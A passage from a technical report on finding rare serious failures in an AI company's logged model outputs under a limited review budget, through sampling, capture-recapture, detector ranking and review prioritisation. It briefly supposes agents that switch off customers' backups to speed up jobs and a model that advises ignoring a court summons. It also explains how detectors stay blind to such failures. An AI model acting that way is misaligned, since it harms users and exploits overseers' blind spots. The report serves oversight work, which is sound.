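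With nine opinions per output, the company could review only 222 outputs a month, so this approach suits a small set of difficult cases better than the main queue. The company would also need enough known failures to estimate α and β.

### Reading twice

In double reading, two people review the same output independently, and the output counts as a possible failure if either flags it. If each person misses 30% of failures and their mistakes are independent, the two together miss 9%.

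With a fixed budget, though, the company can review only half as many outputs if two reviewers read each one. In a queue where 2% of outputs are serious failures, reviewers who read 2,000 outputs once each see 40 failures and find 28. If they use the same time to read 1,000 outputs twice each, they see 20 failures and find 18. If half of the failures each reviewer misses are ones that no reviewer would recognize, they find only 16 or 17 by double reading.

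After the 2,000 single reads, the outputs that reviewers passed still contain 12 failures, or about 0.6%. Rereading them is worthwhile only once the failure rate among unread outputs falls below that, which can happen when the company sorts outputs by a detector's score. In the earlier example with 258 failures in the top 2,000 outputs, reviewers would find about 181 in one reading and miss 77, about 4% of the outputs they passed. About 3.5% of the next 2,000 outputs are failures, so rereading the top of the list would do slightly better than continuing down it. In practice the two options are probably about equal, since failures that one person misses are likely to be harder than average to spot.

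Evidence on whether double reading helps with rare targets is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over double screening, so inserting them isn't clearly a better use of the time.

Combining verdicts by majority vote can also miss more failures than relying on one reviewer. In a study by Epping and colleagues, majority votes of seven students missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individual students did. This happens whenever each person misses more than half. If three independent reviewers each miss 51% of failures, a majority vote misses about 52%, but all three reviewers miss together only about 13%. One reviewer's flag should therefore be enough to prompt a closer look at a possible serious failure.

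A second opinion on flagged outputs is often necessary and takes little work. Suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs is a serious failure, and reviewers miss 30% of these failures and wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs. A random sample of 2,000 outputs a month would then produce about two false alarms and only 0.14 real finds. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* gives the base rate at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out as f / (1 − r + f), where r is the share of failures reviewers recognize and f is the share of acceptable outputs they wrongly flag. In this example that rate is 0.33%, and below it the measured failure rate is too high despite the missed failures. Having a second person check the two false alarms adds only two reviews a month.

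### Elusion samples

More careful reading can't catch failures in outputs that nobody reads. Lawyers face this problem when they have to hand over relevant documents from a collection too large to read. Software ranks the documents, people review those most likely to be relevant, and the team sets the rest aside. To check for missed documents, the team can read a random sample of the ones it set aside. The share of all the set-aside documents that are relevant is called elusion.

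Suppose reviewers have found 9,000 relevant documents and set aside 100,000 others. A random sample of 2,399 of the set-aside documents contains 24 relevant ones, so elusion is about 1% and roughly 1,000 relevant documents remain. The reviewers have therefore found about 90% of the relevant documents, with a 95% interval of 86% to 93%.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how sampling 2,399 documents became a habit in legal review because it gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence. A margin of five points takes 385 documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that it would be clearer to state the sample size. A margin of two points is useless for serious AI failures, since 2% of the company's monthly outputs is 200,000.

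In the running example, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate misses 100 serious failures among about 9.9 million unflagged outputs. If the company reads 500 of these at random, the sample has a 0.5% chance of containing one of the failures. The company will almost certainly find no failures, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the number missed would still be about 59,000. If reviewers miss 30% of failures, the limit rises to about 84,000. For a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one of the 100, the company would have to read about 297,000 unflagged outputs, which is more than twelve years of reviews.

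Reviewing some unflagged cases is more productive when errors are common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main American food-assistance program. When the AI caught every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met a target using AI flags alone, and 27 met it when staff also did ordinary reviews. When the AI caught only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary reviews made the results less dependent on the AI because staff could find errors it hadn't flagged.

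Missing some documents in a legal case may also do less harm than missing some AI failures. Roitblat (2022) argues in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, using a model and two datasets, that the documents a search misses seldom cover topics absent from those it finds. Ten more emails about the same contract may add nothing. But each serious AI failure can harm a different person, even if the company has seen that kind of failure before.

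The failures that automatic reviewers miss can also differ in kind from those they catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A company whose automatic reviewers had the same weakness might find hundreds of harmful statements and never notice that its model leaves out warnings.

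### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, there must be many fish they haven't caught. Software engineers have used the same idea since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a program. A company can likewise compare the failures found by two detectors to estimate how many both missed.

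Suppose one detector finds 60 confirmed serious failures, another finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it also finds 20% of all failures, its 40 finds imply a total of 200:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each detector found and m is the number they have in common. Together they found 88 different failures, so the estimate implies that 112 remain. With small counts, this formula tends to give totals that are too high. Chapman's version, as given in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), corrects for this:

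estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

A standard 95% interval runs from about 117 to 265.

The calculation assumes that the second detector is no more likely to find a failure the first one found than any other failure. Suppose the month's 1,000 serious failures consist of 200 easy ones, such as explicit instructions for violence, and 800 subtle ones that neither detector can recognize. The first detector finds 60 of the easy failures and the second finds 40. If the detectors are independent within this group, both find the same 12, as before. The estimate is again 200 and the interval still ends at 265, because the overlap gives no information about the 800 failures that neither detector can recognize.

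Less extreme differences in difficulty cause the same error. If r₁ and r₂ are the two detectors' chances of finding a particular failure, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total × (average r₁ × average r₂) / average of (r₁ × r₂)

The estimate is too low whenever failures that are easier for one detector to catch are also easier for the other. In the example, the detectors' average chances of catching a failure are 0.06 and 0.04, and the average product of the two chances is 0.012, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.0024 / 0.012 = 200. If the detectors specialize in different kinds of failure, the estimate is too high. If they caught no failures in common, Chapman's formula would give 2,500.

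Cases that are easy for one AI detector are likely to be easy for another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items that one model had got wrong with high confidence. The three models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. A capture–recapture estimate from two AI detectors is therefore best read as a rough minimum.

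False flags raise the estimate. If the second detector's list also contained 40 unconfirmed flags on acceptable outputs, n₂ would be 80 and the estimate would double to 400. People therefore have to check the flags first, which takes a lot of work when fewer than 1% of them are right.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture in runs where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro replayed agents' actions on a test system while shutting down and restarting the relays that carried its logs, so some actions were missing from every log. When Theodoro compared the logs with a third record, the system's final state, the estimate's 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, excluding another 23 with integrity problems. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs, and the estimate was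 too low by 54 actions on average, because the same shutdown had removed actions from both logs.

The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

The company should therefore choose two sources that find failures for different reasons. User complaints would probably complement an AI detector better than a second AI detector would, although users won't complain about harm they don't notice. Only a random sample is certain to be independent of the detector. But a monthly sample of 2,000 outputs contains 0.2 serious failures on average, so the company would need about four years to collect ten to compare with the detector's list, and longer if reviewers missed some.

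## Studies that compare the methods

Several studies have compared selection methods on the same items. Their targets range from mistakes that occur in 40% of items to responses rarer than 1 in 10,000. Rarity affects the results as much as the choice of method does, because lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. A perfect method has a lift of at most 2.5 when 40% of items are failures, but its lift could reach 100 when 1% are.

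### Common failures in software tests

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* covers 17 language models that classify code. Some judged whether two pieces of code do the same thing, some looked for security vulnerabilities, and others looked for "technical debt", meaning maintenance problems that programmers had admitted to. A wrong label counted as a failure. On average, the models mislabeled about 20% of the code pairs and close to 40% of the cases in the other two tasks.

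The paper separates signals, which give each item a risk score, from strategies, which turn the scores into a sample. Four of the seven signals measured the model's uncertainty about its answer, and the other three measured how much an item differed from the training data. One of these three, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), divides the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. A value above 1 means the item looks more like another class than like the predicted one.

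One of the 13 strategies was simple random sampling, which ignores the signals. The table shows the average number of failures in 200 reviews. KCenterHT, in the last column, spreads its strata over the whole range of risk scores and samples at random within each.

| Task | Random choice | Best combination | Lift of the best | KCenterHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code pairs | 41 | 97 | 2.4 | 39–42 |
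| Technical debt | 80 | 126 | 1.6 | 79–80 |
| Vulnerabilities | 77 | 95 | 1.2 | 76–77 |

KCenterHT was one of the two most accurate strategies for estimating how often the models were wrong, but it found hardly any more failures than random choice. The best combination for finding failures in code pairs was worse than random sampling at estimating accuracy, with a typical error of 9.4 percentage points compared with 2.5.

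No combination was best on every task. Sampling in proportion to DSA was best on code pairs, but on vulnerabilities it found only 68 failures, fewer than random choice. On technical debt, the best strategy was one that keeps shifting reviews toward strata where failures have been found or few outputs have been reviewed, much like the formula Lakkaraju and colleagues used. It was also a reasonable compromise between finding failures and estimating accurately, with an estimation error of 4.0 points against 3.4 for random sampling.

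Signals based on a model's uncertainty can find only a limited number of failures in a given number of reviews. If a yes-or-no classifier gives accurate probabilities, it is wrong half the time on the items it is least sure about, so reviewing 200 of those items will find about 100 failures. The best result on vulnerabilities, 95 failures, came from an uncertainty signal and is close to this limit.

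The same limit looks much better when failures are rarer. One of the three models that compared code pairs was wrong only 1% of the time, so random choice would find two of its failures in 200 reviews. A strategy that favored low-confidence answers found an average of 83 failures across the three models, and the counts varied so little that it must have found nearly 80 for this model. That would be a lift of almost 40, although the same combination's lift across all three models was only 2.

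DeepSample tested eight strategies on image classifiers and found that those good at estimating accuracy were usually different from those good at finding failures. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) then applied DeepSample to DistilBERT, a small language model that labeled texts as positive or negative and got 8% to 11% of them wrong. With 200 reviews, random choice found 17 to 22 failures, depending on the dataset, stratified sampling by the model's confidence found 70 to 79, and weighting individual items by confidence found 75 to 85. The last method can draw the same item twice, so its count may include some failures more than once.

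The two studies got different results for the same strategies. Stratified sampling by confidence had a lift of about 4 on DistilBERT, but at most 1.3 on the code models. Another strategy, when paired with confidence, found fewer failures than random choice on all three DistilBERT datasets, but twice as many as random choice on code pairs. The studies may have turned confidence into risk scores differently. Even if that explains the results, a company can't safely pick a strategy from a published ranking, and should try a few on its own outputs first.

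An AI company would also need different signals. These classifiers give a probability to each label on a short list, but a chatbot's reply has no such list. The paper on code models left out text generation for this reason. The company would have to use a detector's uncertainty instead of the chatbot's own. Computing the signals for the code models took a median of about 146 seconds per 1,000 items, which would come to 17 days for 10 million outputs on similar hardware.

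### Relevant documents in legal cases

Lawyers often look for documents that make up about 1% of a collection. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared three ways of choosing the documents that train a ranking program. It used eight collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents each, four from a public research competition and four from real legal matters.

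In highest-score selection, people read the 1,000 documents the program ranks as most likely to be relevant. The program learns from their verdicts and reranks the rest, repeating this until people have found enough relevant documents. In uncertainty sampling, people first label the documents whose predicted relevance is least certain, then at some point stop training the program and read down its final ranking. The third method is the same as uncertainty sampling, except that people train the program on random documents.

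The table shows how many documents people had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones:

| Share relevant | Highest score | Least certain | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
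| 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Highest-score selection did best or tied for best in every collection. Random training took about twice as many reviews in the collection with the most relevant documents and 16 times as many in the one with the fewest. Random training still took far fewer reviews than reading documents in random order, which would have taken about 543,000 reviews in the first row. Highest-score selection had a lift of about 90 over random order in that row.

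Cormack and Grossman had uncertainty sampling stop training at the best possible point, which nobody would know in advance. Only for that reason does it look almost as good in the table. In the third collection, people who stopped training after 2,000 documents would have had to read 210,000 in total instead of 12,000. Highest-score selection avoids this problem because it has no separate training stage.

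Lewis and Gale found that uncertainty sampling produced better classifiers than labeling the highest-scoring headlines. This is compatible with Cormack and Grossman's result, because Lewis and Gale measured the quality of the final classifier, while Cormack and Grossman counted the relevant documents people read along the way. Cormack and Grossman's measure matches the goal of someone looking for serious failures.

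A simulated reviewer supplied the verdicts in these tests. For the four competition tasks, it used labels from an earlier review that had used highest-score selection, which may have given that method an advantage. However, Cormack and Grossman scored these four tasks using labels from other assessors. In the four legal matters, documents that nobody had read in the original case counted as irrelevant, so a method would have got no credit for finding relevant documents of a kind the lawyers had overlooked.

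Some lawyers worried that choosing training documents nonrandomly would bias the program against some kinds of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman reply that random training has this problem too. In their example, a collection contains a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets. Perhaps none of those would be relevant, and the program could learn that spreadsheets are irrelevant.

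They doubt that a bias would last through many rounds of highest-score selection. That is plausible for legal documents, because people read thousands of them and the relevant ones are often about the same few subjects. It is less convincing for AI failures, which can have little in common. Even after many rounds, a detector trained on one kind of failure may never score another kind high enough for anyone to read it.

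### Where the first failures come from

Highest-score selection normally began with 1,000 documents from a keyword search. Cormack and Grossman also tried starting with 1,000 random ones. In most collections this made little difference, but in the one where only 0.25% of documents were relevant, the random set contained just two relevant documents. The number of reviews needed to find 75% of the relevant documents rose from 6,000 to 637,000, more than reading in random order would have taken. With uncertainty sampling, it rose to 614,000.

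The keyword search for this collection looked for any of five terms, such as "forecast" and "earnings". Only 3.4% of the documents it found were relevant, but that still put about 34 relevant ones in the first 1,000. In the running example, 1,000 random outputs would contain 0.1 serious failures on average, so a random start would almost always find none.

A version of the guessing game from *Query by Committee* shows that the first example matters so much because clever selection helps only after it is found. Suppose the failures are all the numbers in a hidden interval between 0 and 1, and the interval is 1/10,000 wide. Each query reveals whether one chosen number is a failure. Finding any failure takes about 10,000 random queries on average. Once a person has found one, each end of the interval must be within 1/10,000 of it. Repeatedly halving that distance locates each end to within about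 one ten-millionth in ten queries, or 20 queries for both ends.

Attenberg and Provost encountered this problem in online advertising, where companies don't want their ads to appear next to hate speech or pornography. Depending on the category, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million pages were objectionable. In *Why label when you can search?* (2010), they proposed that people look for examples themselves, using a search engine and their knowledge of the subject. Their earlier working paper, *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), describes the tests.

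They compared this directed search with uncertainty sampling and with a form of query by committee that favors the rare class. A classifier trained on very few examples of hate speech can label hateful pages harmless with high confidence. Neither method then selects those pages, so people mostly label more harmless ones. Attenberg and Provost report that in very extreme cases, active learning found no examples of the rare class.

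Directed search improved the classifiers much faster on six collections of text, in which the rare class made up about 0.5% to 5% of items. These targets were at least 50 times as common as the serious failures in the running example. For rarer targets, Attenberg and Provost relied on the trend in their results and on their experience at an advertising company. They also measured how well the classifiers worked, not how many rare pages people found.

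The searching was also simulated. The program drew items at random from each class, half of them from the rare one. This assumes that a person searching for hate speech would find typical examples, but real searchers find the kinds they think to look for. Attenberg and Provost had seen a similar problem with keyword filters, which raised the share of objectionable pages among those that remained but favored particular kinds.

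Attenberg and Provost found that mixing searching and labeling could beat either alone when searching was expensive enough, relative to labeling, that neither was clearly better. Their company used such a mixture. *Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* supports this finding with simulated users who began with no labeled documents. Adding text search to the early sampling gave the classifier positive examples without making it worse on new documents, but users could no longer get an unbiased estimate of its performance from the same labels.

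For an AI company, searching can take a lot of time and still be worthwhile. In the running example, random review takes 833 hours per serious failure. If an employee spends a full week on user complaints, past incidents and text searches of the logs, and finds one serious failure, that is about 20 times faster.

### Rare failures in language models

People who test a language model can also generate new outputs from it, as many as their budget allows. They can change the prompts, or how the model generates responses, until failures become common enough to study.

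An early example is *Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024), which considers an auditor who can ask a model the same question 1,000 times and wants to find its worst answers. One question was whether to ignore a court summons in a civil lawsuit. Of 1,000 ordinary responses from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, Bell and Fonseca judged six catastrophic, including one that told the user there was no obligation to comply.

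Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely words. Bell and Fonseca varied it from response to response and recorded how probable each response would have been at the normal setting. They used these records to learn which temperatures produce responses of a given probability, and then generated sets with chosen mixes of likely and unlikely responses. An even mix contained 19 catastrophic responses per 1,000, a lift of about 3, and a mix weighted toward unlikely responses contained 28, a lift of about 5.

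Many of the catastrophic responses weren't especially improbable as a whole. A few unlikely opening words, such as "Yes, it's okay", could lead to a long passage of words that were quite likely after that start. This is one more reason why a score for unusual text may not pick out a harmful answer in logs.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how common such answers are. It gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around their training. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. When it gave 10,000 varied responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

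An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and one false alarm in 10,000 tries is enough to make a safe request look dangerous. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers would do this to 63% of safe requests. Olmo's result suggests that this judge was much more accurate. Even if all of Olmo's 17.9% were false alarms, spread evenly, the judge's false-positive rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. Most of Llama's failures are therefore probably real, unless Llama's acceptable answers were harder to judge than Olmo's.

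The paper's importance sampling, described earlier, avoids generating 10,000 responses each time. The paper makes the less safe model by taking the average difference between the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, and adding a multiple of this to the activations as the model writes. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. The paper keeps the altered model close to the original by blending the two, or by using the altered model for only the first few words. Bell and Fonseca's observation about opening words probably explains why the second option can work.

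This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. It could estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, while 500 responses from ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of containing even one failure. It requires access to the model's weights, which an AI company has for its own models.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, changed the prompts instead. Five nines means 99.999% accuracy, or one mistake in 100,000. Ordinary sampling takes about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate that low with a standard error one-tenth its size. Kim and colleagues used math word problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each.

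The mistakes turned out to be concentrated on a few versions. In a problem about colored juggling balls, about 82% of one model's mistakes occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such patterns automatically:

1. Fill in the blanks at random and run the model on a batch of problems.
2. See which names and numbers are common among the mistakes, and make them more likely in the next batch.
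3. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in some purely random problems so that no mistake can get an enormous weight.
4. Estimate the failure rate by giving each mistake a weight that corrects for how often its version was chosen.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random choice for the same precision. This was on a problem where one number accounted for 81% of the mistakes. Most reductions were much smaller, between about 1 and 17 times. On another problem, where the same model was wrong 2.6% of the time and its mistakes were more spread out, the method did not reduce the number of runs.

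The savings also depended on what counted as a mistake. The model answered each version 16 times, and Kim and colleagues counted a mistake if the majority answer was wrong. When they used the majority of only four answers, the saving on that problem almost disappeared, because more of the mistakes were random slips. Users of an AI product normally see a single answer, so a company's savings would probably be closer to the smaller figure.

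This method also needs a first failure to work from. If a batch contains no failures, the next batch is chosen just as randomly. With batches of 2,000 and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that would happen in 82% of rounds. Kim and colleagues used batches of up to 100,000 and left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* examines prompts that have passed a first test. Two small models answered 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.5% of responses were unsafe in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. So the first run measured the overall rate well but missed about half the prompts that could fail.

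| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that passed all five tries | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Share of these that failed later | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| Share that failed in the riskiest tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Lift of the riskiest tenth | 2.5 | 1.9 |

A program trained on the first five tries ranked the prompts by risk. A much simpler rule did almost as well, with lifts of 2.3 and 1.8. For each prompt, it counted how many of the 20 prompts closest in meaning had failed in the first run. The AI judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses, so some of the hidden failures are probably the judge's mistakes.

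### From new outputs to old logs

These four methods all generate new outputs, so they can identify risky prompts but not the harmful replies in a company's logs. Suppose a logged prompt has a 1% chance of producing a serious failure each time the model answers it. Even if the company discovers this, there is a 99% chance that the reply the user got was fine. That reply is still worth reading, since 1% is 100 times the base rate.

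A prompt that fails 1% of the time must be run about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so testing every prompt in the running example would take 3 billion runs a month. Rerunning an agent that made payments or deleted files would also require a safe copy of everything it could access.

A less demanding approach is to test a few thousand prompts thoroughly, then read logged replies to prompts that resemble the ones that failed. Results from the simple neighbor rule suggest that this could work, but its lift of about 2 would hardly help with failures this rare. A logged prompt can also be much safer or more dangerous than a tested one that looks almost the same. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model to reword harmful requests without changing their meaning. For one request about spreading hostility toward foreigners, rewording raised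 the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

The concentration of failures that Kim and colleagues found would be more useful if it also held for ordinary conversations. Suppose 80% of the company's serious failures come from a feature that produces 1% of its outputs. Reviewers who read 2,000 of that feature's outputs at random would find 16 failures, a lift of 80. The company would need perhaps five or ten known failures to compare before it could notice the pattern.

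The legal results apply more directly, because lawyers choose from documents that already exist. To find 75% of the relevant documents with highest-score selection, people also read between about 0.5% and 1.6% of the irrelevant ones. This range didn't depend much on how rare the relevant documents were. If a detector separated serious failures from acceptable outputs equally well, the roughly 55,000 to 155,000 highest-scoring outputs in the running example would include 750 failures. People who read 2,000 of these outputs at random would find about 10 to 27 failures, and somewhat more if they read the highest-scoring ones first.

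That estimate is optimistic because the legal programs had learned from about 900 to 12,000 relevant documents by then, and a company that finds 20 serious failures a month would need almost four years to collect 900. But the company might do better with today's language models, which can follow a written policy without thousands of examples. The legal study used a simple classifier that compared four-character pieces of text.

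The software tests carry over least well. A lift of almost 40 at a 1% base rate is encouraging, but it depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong, and a chatbot can recommend a fatal dose without showing doubt.

### The comparison nobody has run

No published study appears to have compared random, stratified, disagreement, reward-margin, outlier and automatic-reviewer selection on the same real logs, with failures as rare as 1 in 10,000. Researchers study more common targets because they need a label for every item to calculate recall, and nobody can label 10 million outputs by hand.

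A company could rank the methods without knowing how many failures there are in total. Each of the six methods would choose 2,000 outputs from the same month. The company would mix the selections together, and people would count the serious failures without knowing which method had chosen each output. This would take up to 12,000 reviews, or six months of the budget.

The result would be clear only if some of the methods work well. If one method has a lift of 100 and another a lift of 50, they will find 20 and 10 failures on average, and the better one will find more about 96% of the time. With lifts of 10 and 5, they will find two failures and one on average, and the better one will find more only about 61% of the time.

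The company could also test the methods by adding 500 staged failures to a copy of the month's logs and counting how many each method selects. Nobody would need to read the outputs, because the company already knows which ones it planted. A method with a lift of 100 would select about ten of the staged failures. However, the methods might rank differently on real failures, especially if the staged ones are more obvious or resemble the examples the company used to train its detectors.

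## Dividing a review budget

So far, this report has counted every serious failure the same. But an agent that wipes a hospital's records does far more harm than one that loses a single customer's files, and a failure that is still going on is more urgent than one that ended last week. A company with 2,000 reviews a month has to decide what people should read first and how many reviews to set aside for looking for failures that its detector doesn't recognize.

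### Ranking outputs by harm

One way to rank outputs is to estimate how much harm a review would prevent for each minute it takes:

priority = chance of failure × severity × exposure still to come × chance that action helps ÷ review time

Severity is the harm to each person affected, and exposure is the number of people the failure would still affect if nobody stepped in.

Suppose two outputs are waiting for review. One is a chatbot reply that probably gave a customer the wrong refund rule. The other is the transcript of an agent that is updating medication records and has ten patients left. The table adds one factor at a time:

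| Factor added (reply, transcript) | Reply | Transcript | Read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure (60%, 10%) | 0.6 | 0.1 | Reply |
| Severity (1, 20) | 0.6 | 2 | Transcript |
| Minutes to review (2, 30) | 0.3 | 0.07 | Reply |
| People still exposed (1, 10) | 0.3 | 0.67 | Transcript |
| Chance that action helps (50%, 90%) | 0.15 | 0.6 | Transcript |

Someone has to decide that a wrong medication record is, say, 20 times as bad as a wrong refund rule, and people will disagree about the number. But the transcript still has priority for review as long as the number is above 5, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

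The chance of failure has to be a real probability, which a detector's score usually isn't. A detector might score two outputs 0.9 and 0.3 when their actual chances of being serious failures are 13% and 0.1%. Using the raw scores would give the second output far too much priority. The company can correct this by having people read some outputs from each range of scores and using the failure rates they find in place of the raw scores.

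### How Meta ranks its moderation queue

Social media companies rank posts in a similar way. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company had begun ranking reported posts by how severe the harm was, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules. It had previously reviewed them simply in chronological order. Meta still listed these three factors in November 2024. Posts that could lead to harm offline, such as those related to terrorism and suicide, are among the first that human reviewers see, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

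Meta's moderators used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, but the company found that too many of these were mild or clearly within the rules. Meta may now remove a post automatically when its software is nearly certain that the post breaks the rules, which leaves moderators more time to review less certain cases.

Few chatbot replies spread the way a social media post does, but a failure can still do much more harm after it first happens. An agent may still be running, or the model may repeat the mistake with thousands of other users until the company fixes it.

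### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

The company in the running example can read about 95 outputs per working day. Suppose it sets a threshold that normally produces 95 flags a day, and one day there are 285. Reviewers will need two extra days to catch up, and in the meantime any agents whose flagged outputs are waiting for review can keep working.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds are inefficient for this reason. Their rule sends a post to people only if

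β × expected loss per hour × hours in view ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

The expected loss is what the platform risks by relying on the software's decision, and β sets how much that loss matters compared with delay. If a post has an expected loss of 0.2 an hour and will be in view for 100 hours, its total expected loss is 20. With β = 0.5, the post joins the queue only if at most ten similar posts are waiting. When reviewers are free, posts with a smaller total loss can also join.

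Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform that lost more than three quarters of its review capacity for a fifth of the time. Their rule did almost as well as a benchmark that allowed for the changes in capacity, while five rules that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. However, they simulated only two kinds of post, and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes and that the platform knows how long each post will stay in view.

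This suggests that an AI company should re-rank its flags whenever a reviewer is free, instead of working through them in the order they were raised. A flag on an agent that finished yesterday may no longer be worth reading before a new one.

### Does a priority score help?

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a priority score on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. The score multiplied the estimated chance of an error by its severity and by how easy that type of error is to correct. The review budget covered 144 answers, or 20%.

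| Share of wrong answers | Ranked by chance of error | Ranked by priority score |
|---|---|---|
| Not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Not corrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Not reviewed, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The near tie in the first row is little evidence of which ranking is better. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, so neither method had room to improve.

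In the second row, the priority score selected about 102 correctable errors, compared with 43 for the ranking by chance of error. This gain depends heavily on how Park and colleagues set up the test. They chose the severity and ease-of-correction values by hand, treated all reviews as equally long, and used fixed rules instead of human reviewers to decide which errors could be corrected. Those rules depended largely on the type of error, as the priority score did. When Park and colleagues raised the two values behind ease of correction by 0.2 each, the gain disappeared.

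The third row is the most worrying for anyone looking for serious failures. A wrong number had a severity of 1 and an ease of correction of 1, while a wrong conclusion had 3 and 0.2. Multiplying these gives 1 for the wrong number and 0.6 for the wrong conclusion, so the wrong number ranked first when the estimated chance of error was the same. Blocking a wrong answer that nobody could correct also earned no credit in the test. An AI company should count any action that prevents harm, such as stopping an agent or warning a user, so that serious failures don't lose priority because they are hard to correct.

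### Why a detector can stay blind to a kind of failure

Suppose the company's agents start switching off customers' backups to make jobs run faster. This adds 200 serious failures a month, but the detector rates the transcripts as harmless, so nobody reads them or labels them as failures. When the company retrains the detector on its reviewers' verdicts, the detector gets better at catching the kinds of failure it already flags, but not the switched-off backups.

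This feedback loop can arise wherever software chooses its own training examples. Meta, for example, uses moderators' decisions to train the technology that helps decide what moderators see. The random samples Meta uses to measure prevalence should reveal a large problem that the ranking misses, but a small one could go unnoticed.

In another simulation by Lykouris and Weng, one kind of post was harmful half the time, and the other was harmful 95% of the time but stayed in view for only a tenth as long. The system used optimistic estimates of how useful a review of each kind would be. But the first kind always had the longer queue, so people reviewed none of the second kind in 100,000 rounds, and the system never learned how often those posts were harmful.

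Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post the system couldn't yet classify. The system then learned early that the second kind was harmful. Reserving only one place at a time kept these posts from taking too much of the reviewers' time.

### A bandit rule for exploring

Researchers call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far, or try others that might pay more.

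The simplest way to explore is to use part of the budget on randomly chosen outputs. If the company used 10% of its budget this way, it would read 200 outputs a month and find one of the backup failures about once every 21 years. For failures this rare, it has to explore groups of outputs in which unknown failures may be more common. It can find these groups using signals such as user complaints, odd sequences of tool calls and strongly negative reward margins.

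With 500 reviews a month for exploring these three signals, the company could use the following rule:

1. Read 100 outputs from each signal. Suppose people find one serious failure among the complaints, none among the odd tool sequences and two among the negative margins.
2. Score each signal as (failures found + 1) ÷ outputs read. The scores are 2%, 1% and 3%.
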